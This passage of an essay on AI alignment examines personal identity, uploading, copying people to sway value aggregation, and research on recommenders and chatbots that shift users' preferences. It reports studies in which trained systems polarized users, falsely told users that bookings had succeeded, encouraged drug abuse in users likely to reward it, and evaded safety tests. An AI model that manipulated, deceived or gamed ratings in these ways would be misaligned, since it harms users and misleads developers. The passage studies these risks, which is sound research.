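Uploading raises a more basic problem, because the AI has to decide who the person is before it can ask what they want. The technology is far off for humans, whose brains have about 86 billion neurons, compared with about 140,000 in a fruit fly. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human brain emulation might come within our lifetime. In a technical review of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) leave aside whether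 a brain emulation would preserve someone's personality, but the designer of a value pointer has to address that question.

Suppose Nadia longs to return to her home town, which is now at the bottom of a reservoir. An AI makes a perfect copy of her mind on a computer. Does "Nadia" now refer to the copy?

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives an argument that an upload can be the same person as the original. In it, engineers replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. It's hard to believe that Dave dies in any one month, since every replacement is equally small. So he is still Dave after 100 months, when his whole brain is artificial.

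A second argument supports the opposite conclusion. If engineers copy Dave's brain without harming it, there are two minds, which Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is the one who keeps Dave's home and friends, which suggests that DigiDave is someone else. Destroying BioDave's brain wouldn't seem to change that.

Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading but unsure about the instant, destructive kind. Philosophers also disagree about a similar case, in which a machine destroys someone's body and rebuilds it from new matter. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and 31 percent that the person dies.

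Parfit's answer, as Chalmers reports it, is that identity isn't what matters for survival. When one person divides into two, the original isn't identical to either, but is related to both in the way that matters. A designer could therefore have the AI follow whoever continues Nadia's memories and character in the right way, even if there are two such people. A faithful copy initially wants the same things as the original, so the choice of whom to follow mainly affects practical matters such as who gets Nadia's apartment.

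Copying Nadia faithfully doesn't make her much easier to satisfy, either. The AI could put the copy in a simulation of the town before the flood, but if Nadia wants the real town back, so will the copy. *3. Uploading*, an essay on how a society should treat uploaded people, similarly argues that virtual palaces wouldn't satisfy dictators, because they would also want power over other people and luxuries for their relatives in the physical world.

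### A copy with one desire weakened

Now suppose the AI makes Nadia's longing for the town 1 percent weaker in the copy. Ordinary people change more than that in a week, so if Nadia survives as a faithful copy under some theory, she probably survives as this one too. If the AI repeats the change until the longing is gone, the argument about Dave's brain seems to apply again. Nadia doesn't stop existing at any stage, and a pointer that follows her now points to someone who no longer misses the town.

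Theories of personal identity can't settle whether this change should count, because they concern whether a person still exists, and a person can survive brainwashing. Chalmers also suggests that someone could survive even a complete change in how their mind works, if it happened one component at a time with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. This may reassure people who hope to be uploaded, but it protects their values no more than approving a hundred small steps did.

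An AI can still have an incentive to alter people even if its designer treats survival as a matter of degree and gives an altered copy less weight. Suppose the original Nadia scores her life at 50 and the copy without the longing scores hers at 90. If the AI treats the copy as 99 percent Nadia, the copy's score counts for 89.1, which is still well above 50. The incentive disappears only if the copy counts as less than about 56 percent Nadia, which seems far too low for someone who has lost a single wish.

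Asking the copy won't necessarily reveal a problem. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company adjusts her until she deeply holds the values it wants and they feel like her own. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on them. Bradley and Saad argue that treating Emma like this would wrong her. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* likewise calls editing an upload's motivations brainwashing.

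Uploading offers one safeguard that biology doesn't. Someone who keeps a backup of Nadia from before the change can run it later and ask what she thinks of the person she became. That would help any rule that depends on the earlier self's approval. But whoever controls the backup can ask many times, in different ways, and keep only the run in which she says yes. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company repeatedly erases Emma's memory and tests her again.

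### Many copies

An AI can also gain from copying people without changing what anyone wants. In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a short story on LessWrong, Dr. Evil learns that a rival group will launch an AI based on CEV in a week. He uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, giving each a slightly different experience so that the AI will count them separately. If the AI weights everyone equally, the other eight billion people together have about 0.8 percent of the total.

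An AI that served people as they now are could raise their average satisfaction by copying whoever was easiest to satisfy. If the copies score their lives at 100 and everyone else averages 40, a trillion copies raise the average to about 99.5. Copying changes nobody's preferences, so a rule that only restricts changes to people's preferences would not prevent this.

Fixing the target population at launch excludes copies made later, but Dr. Evil makes his copies before launch. One commenter on the story considers using an earlier population, such as everyone alive in 2000, but asks why that would be fairer than using 1900, since some groups grew faster than others in between. Another suggestion is to count every human mind that could exist. That requires a definition of a human mind, and whoever writes the definition can influence the result. If the definition were based on the average of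 existing people, Dr. Evil could again influence the result by making copies of himself.

*3. Uploading* proposes giving each original biological person one vote, which all of their copies share. Dr. Evil would then gain no votes by copying himself. Over time the rule might become unfair, because two copies who had lived apart for fifty years could be as different as twins, who get a vote each. It's also unclear whose vote Emma should share, since thousands of people contributed to her brain.

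More importantly, the rule protects other people from Nadia's copies but not Nadia herself. If the AI made 99 copies of her that lacked her longing for the town and split her vote equally among all 100, the copies would have 99 percent of it. Nadia would still be alive, with her wishes unchanged, but those wishes would hardly count.

### Making people more capable

Some alterations make people better able to judge what they want. CEV is defined by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and an AI could bring those conditions about by improving their memory and reasoning. The enhanced Nadia could then say what she wanted, and nobody would have to trust the AI's prediction. But if her answer became the AI's target, the AI would have a reason to choose whichever enhancement led to the answer most convenient for it, which might be one that made her more agreeable as well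 as better at reasoning.

Enhancement can also make people harder to satisfy. Someone who learns ten times faster may get bored with most books, and someone who understands medicine may stop accepting vague reassurance. Suppose Nadia scores her life at 60 now but would score it at 40 after enhancement, because she would want things the AI couldn't yet provide. She might still prefer the enhanced life and never want to go back, but an AI that served people as they now are would have a reason to talk her out of it. If it could make her slightly less perceptive without her noticing, it might do that instead.

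Under the initial-reward objective, the AI would enhance Nadia if she wanted that at the start, but would then keep bringing her the books she liked before. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result if she could never have been enhanced without the AI. Requiring her approval both before and after the change handles the case better, since she can agree both times and the AI can then follow her new tastes.

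### Unanimity when nearly any mind is possible

ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of a person the AI could produce, including versions it never would produce, such as the bullied pupil. An AI that could rewrite Nadia's brain would face far more of these vetoes. It couldn't even bring her a cup of tea, because it could produce a version of her who finds tea disgusting.

In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, suppose that for every policy π whose results differ from those of doing nothing, Θ contains some θ for which

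EU_θ(π) < EU_θ(π_noop)

Then every policy that makes a difference fails. An AI able to produce nearly any mind would therefore have to do almost nothing.

Carroll and colleagues count only cognitive states that some policy could produce, so a designer could make the rule more permissive by keeping the AI away from gene-editing laboratories and surgical robots. This would work only if the AI couldn't get access to them. Telling it not to use them wouldn't be enough, because some policy could still produce the same cognitive states.

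The designer could instead consult only the original person and the person the plan would produce. That amounts to requiring approval before and after the change, which works for adults such as Nadia but not for someone too young to have an opinion.

### Editing people who cannot yet consent

A newborn can't approve or reject the gene edit that prevents psychopathy. Waiting to ask the adult doesn't help, because an edited adult would probably be glad to have a conscience and an unedited one might be just as glad to lack one. An AI that needs approval only after a change could also leave every living adult alone and give the next generation wants that are easy to satisfy, since those people would have no earlier selves who could object.

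Parents normally consent to medical treatment for their children. But if psychopathy is largely genetic, many children with it will have a parent who is a psychopath, or close to being one, and who may not think the condition needs curing.

One possible test for editing a child's genes is to predict the adults they would become with and without the edit, and to go ahead only if both adults would prefer the edit. Preventing a painful genetic disease would usually pass. Making a child content with very little would usually fail, because the more ambitious adult they could have become would object. Deafness is less clear, since some deaf people see it as part of who they are and others would have welcomed a cure. Which view a child would come to hold may depend on their upbringing, and an AI could influence that too.

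The psychopathy edit fails this test if the unedited adult would value having no conscience. But the test ignores the people that adult might harm. A society might reasonably decide that their safety matters more, as it does when it imprisons violent criminals, but it would then be editing the child for other people's benefit.

Parents already shape their children's values without consent, by raising them in a religion or teaching them to share. Children can later reject much of what they learned, which gives them some of the control that Ammann looks for in a legitimate change. An edit may be harder to reject, particularly if it removes the wish to reject it. If an edit would work equally well on an adult, the AI can wait until the child is old enough to decide. This is possible for the war edit, but the psychopathy edit has to happen while the brain is still developing.

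## What trained systems do when they can change preferences

Even when an AI's goal creates an influence incentive, training may never find a policy that acts on it. Training can produce a policy that scores well but is far from the best one. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because its search stops at a good strategy instead of the best one.

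The studies that test this all concern persuasion and feedback. None let a system use drugs, gene editing or brain implants, or alter uploaded minds, so they bear on physical alteration only indirectly. The arithmetic of a simulation is the same whether a video or a drug changes the simulated preference. But if a conversation's effect on real people soon fades, that doesn't make a lifelong genetic edit any less worrying.

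To confirm the prediction, a study would have to show that people's preferences changed, not just their beliefs; that the change raised the system's score; and that training favored the influence because it raised the score. The last is the hardest to show, because influence can also be a side effect of accurate recommendations.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test for it. Let π be the policy that a recommender learned, and π′ the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users later want. The recommender *exploits* its influence if, in some situation s,

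π(s) ≠ π′(s)

so that it recommends something different because it can change people. The test is a little too broad. A recommender that avoided clickbait because clickbait disillusions readers would also count as exploiting its influence, since it would have no reason to hold back if readers never changed. Still, this is the right comparison to make.

### Simulated recommenders

Early tests used simulated users, partly because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represented a user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users started near 130 degrees, and at each step they drifted toward preferences that they expected the coming recommendations to satisfy. The researchers also made users choose less randomly at 80 and 270 degrees. A recommender gets more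 engagement from users there because they more reliably pick the items they like.

One recommender learned to maximize engagement at the next step only, and another learned to maximize it over the long run. A third also optimized over the long run, but its goal gave equal weight to the real-time, initial-reward and natural-shifts objectives, with a random recommender as the no-AI baseline.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
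|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, with the combined goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender moved users into one region of the circle and got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted one. The content the long-sighted recommender showed users had about zero value by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

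The combined goal kept people's preferences much closer to where they began. It also cut engagement by about 30 percent, to below even the short-sighted recommender's. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company competing for attention might not accept it.

The researchers also trained a model of users on records of users' past choices, so that they could predict these effects before anyone deploys a recommender. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one. It estimated that the unpenalized long-sighted system's three scores would total 8.91, when the true total was 6.33.

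The researchers designed the simulated users so that their preferences could change and changing them would raise the system's score. The experiment showed that the system learned to do this in training, and that systems with a longer horizon influenced users more. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-sighted system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ.

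Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users who were influenced in a different way. Their recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to as much as 75 percent. Studies of real social media users suggested this rule, but the simulation simplifies it greatly.

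With left-wing users, the recommender learned a strategy in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it showed left-wing and centrist ones to identify the type of user. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users, now more partisan, clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategies on partisan users who were not in its training data.

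The middle phase is good evidence that training favored the influence for its payoff. Showing a strong left-winger a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one gives up three quarters of the clicks, so only the later gain can explain that choice. Centrist users provide a further check, since the built-in rule couldn't polarize them and the recommender showed them what they already liked.

However, the polarizing strategy got only about as many clicks as a simple one that recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Training still produced the polarizing strategy every time the researchers repeated the experiment. They had deliberately used a learning method that is guaranteed to find the best policy for a problem this small. The larger-scale methods that companies use have no such guarantee, so they might miss a strategy that gains so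 little.

### Chatbots that learn from simulated ratings

Unlike these recommenders, chatbots have usually been trained to avoid harm, which may stop them from manipulating users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether further training on user feedback would undo this. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had other language models play its users and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on its best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the new version.

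They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and gave good ratings for support. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking, the chatbot's booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel at all.
- In advice, users were unsure about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and could then give higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.
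- In politics, users asked questions that hinted at their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug abuse, so the researchers reran the therapy conversations with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded it. Even when these were just 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from hints in their background and encourage their drug abuse, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the hints did not suggest that they were gullible.

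The researchers tried to fix the problem by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75 percent of the data, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. It scored better on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem had gone away.

The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned a subtler way to steer users away from making them, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

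This study gives strong evidence that training can favor harmful influence because it raises ratings. Ratings rose as the behavior appeared, and a single chatbot treated users differently depending on what they would reward. The evidence that the chatbot changed anyone's preferences is much weaker. The therapy users already wanted to do something harmful, and a user who believes a false booking confirmation still wants the ticket. Talking someone out of a trip comes closer to changing a preference, because it removes a desire that the chatbot can't satisfy.

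The advice conversations are the closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot leads someone into an experience that improves their later ratings. But the researchers built that improvement into the simulated users, and they call the setup unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, and harmful behavior did not increase much compared with one or two steps. This is only weak evidence against the theorem that influence is advantageous at long enough horizons, because training at longer horizons was unstable and the researchers concluded that their method was not good enough at optimizing over many steps. They found similar harmful behavior in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these too were small models from 2024, much weaker than today's best.

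### Whether conversations change what real people want

Simulated users have whatever preferences their designers give them, so only experiments on people can show how easily a chatbot changes real preferences. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that they and their partner liked. After each dilemma, participants completed a values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people in short descriptions.

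For the second dilemma only, 150 of the participants first spent up to ten minutes talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that laid out the considerations.

The conversations moved people's priorities toward their own interests and away from their relations with others. Compared with the readers, the three chatbot groups shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from *self-enhancement*, which covers values such as achievement and power. By the next dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

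Every group answered the same questions, so the questionnaire itself can't explain this result. More likely, the conversations changed which values were on people's minds. Someone who has just talked through a career move may give ambition more weight for a while without becoming a more ambitious person. Even a shift this brief could matter if they accepted a new job before it wore off.

Nothing suggests that the shift helped the chatbots. Participants' opinions of the chatbot, including how they rated its responses and whether they would use it again, did not predict how far their values had moved. The experiment also did not train the chatbots on anyone's reactions. Chatbots from three companies moved people in much the same direction, which might reflect something common to their training or what happens when people talk through a dilemma.

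The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments shifted those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable. The chatbot persuaded people because it was told to, not because it had learned that persuasion earns better ratings.

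A preference for talking to an AI would be more useful to the company that runs the chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another person. They then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

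Most of that gap came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again, rather than from the AI conversations. Based on the group sizes in the study, about 68 percent of the AI group and about 62 percent of the human group had already chosen an AI before the conversations, so the AI group's overall preference hardly moved.

A longer trial gives better evidence of a shift toward AI. Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to ChatGPT about personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. When the conversations turned personal, people came to prefer AI more, and humans less, for discussing personal matters. Their preferences did not shift when the conversations stayed impersonal. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show how people would have changed without it.

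Much of this may be learning. People who talked to an AI in the shorter experiments rated its emotional support 0.91 standard deviations higher than they had expected. Someone who wants comfort and finds that a chatbot provides it has changed their mind about where to get it, but they may value comfort and friendship as much as before. Ceasing to care about having friends to confide in would be a deeper change, and researchers can't tell which change occurred by asking people whom they would rather talk to.

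*Sycophantic* chatbots flatter people or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 12 sessions in which people using such a chatbot came to find human company harder work and less rewarding. If a chatbot is scored on how often people return, this effect could raise its score without the chatbot improving, because human company would have become less attractive. The trial doesn't show that any company trained its chatbot to have that effect.

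Other preferences have changed little despite years of exposure. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had written down in November 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By September 2025, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 percent. Yet when the researchers showed people their old statements, 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. The only preference that became significantly more common was for personalized guidance, which rose from 42.2 to 49.8 percent.

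These figures are evidence against any rapid change in what people want from AI. But it is easy for people to agree with their own old statements, and almost half the participants edited theirs when given the chance, although mostly in small ways. The statements were also about chatbots, so they reveal little about whether people's wider values had changed.

### What real ratings reward

If companies train chatbots on users' ratings, whether those ratings reward influence matters as much as whether influence occurs. In a month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people at first found AI that seeks a relationship with the user appealing, but the appeal wore off with exposure. Similarly, they found emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones in the first session, but there was no reliable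 difference when averaged over the month.

In this study, exposure made people harder to please by changing what they liked. A system that planned for the whole month would have a reason to avoid the relationship-seeking style, just as a recommender that plans ahead avoids clickbait. Training on first-session ratings would still favor that style. The study found that the short-term ratings typical of AI training overestimate how much people will approve of such behavior later.

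*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI models to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The risk to value judgments counted as severe when a user systematically handed moral questions to the AI, such as whether their partner was a bad person. Severe risk of each of the three kinds appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

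Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They found no demonstrable distortion of users' value judgments, but they looked at each conversation separately and could detect such distortion only if the user expressed regret or recognized the problem before the conversation ended. Bob the believer would do neither, so the method is least able to detect the most complete changes in what people value.

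The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values, the share was well below average, probably because many of them regretted what they had done. So ratings may favor risky conversations as long as the user doesn't notice any harm. The researchers can't establish from these ratings that the risk caused the approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

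Companies often train chatbots on the scores of a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer, instead of directly on thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgment, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. This had little effect on the share of answers that took over the user's judgment.

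That is the most direct evidence about whether part of a real training process favors this kind of influence, and it shows no strong bias for or against it. But the test scored each answer on its own, so it could not detect a reward for gradually changing someone so that they give better ratings.

Researchers could test for that by training two chatbots on conversations with real people over several weeks. The first would learn from its users' ratings. The second would learn from ratings by people who had never talked to it, so it would gain nothing from changing its users. If the first chatbot changed its users more, and in ways that raised its ratings, that would be good evidence that training had favored the influence because it raised ratings. Williams and colleagues considered training on real users in their own settings but judged that it would be very costly and might be unethical.
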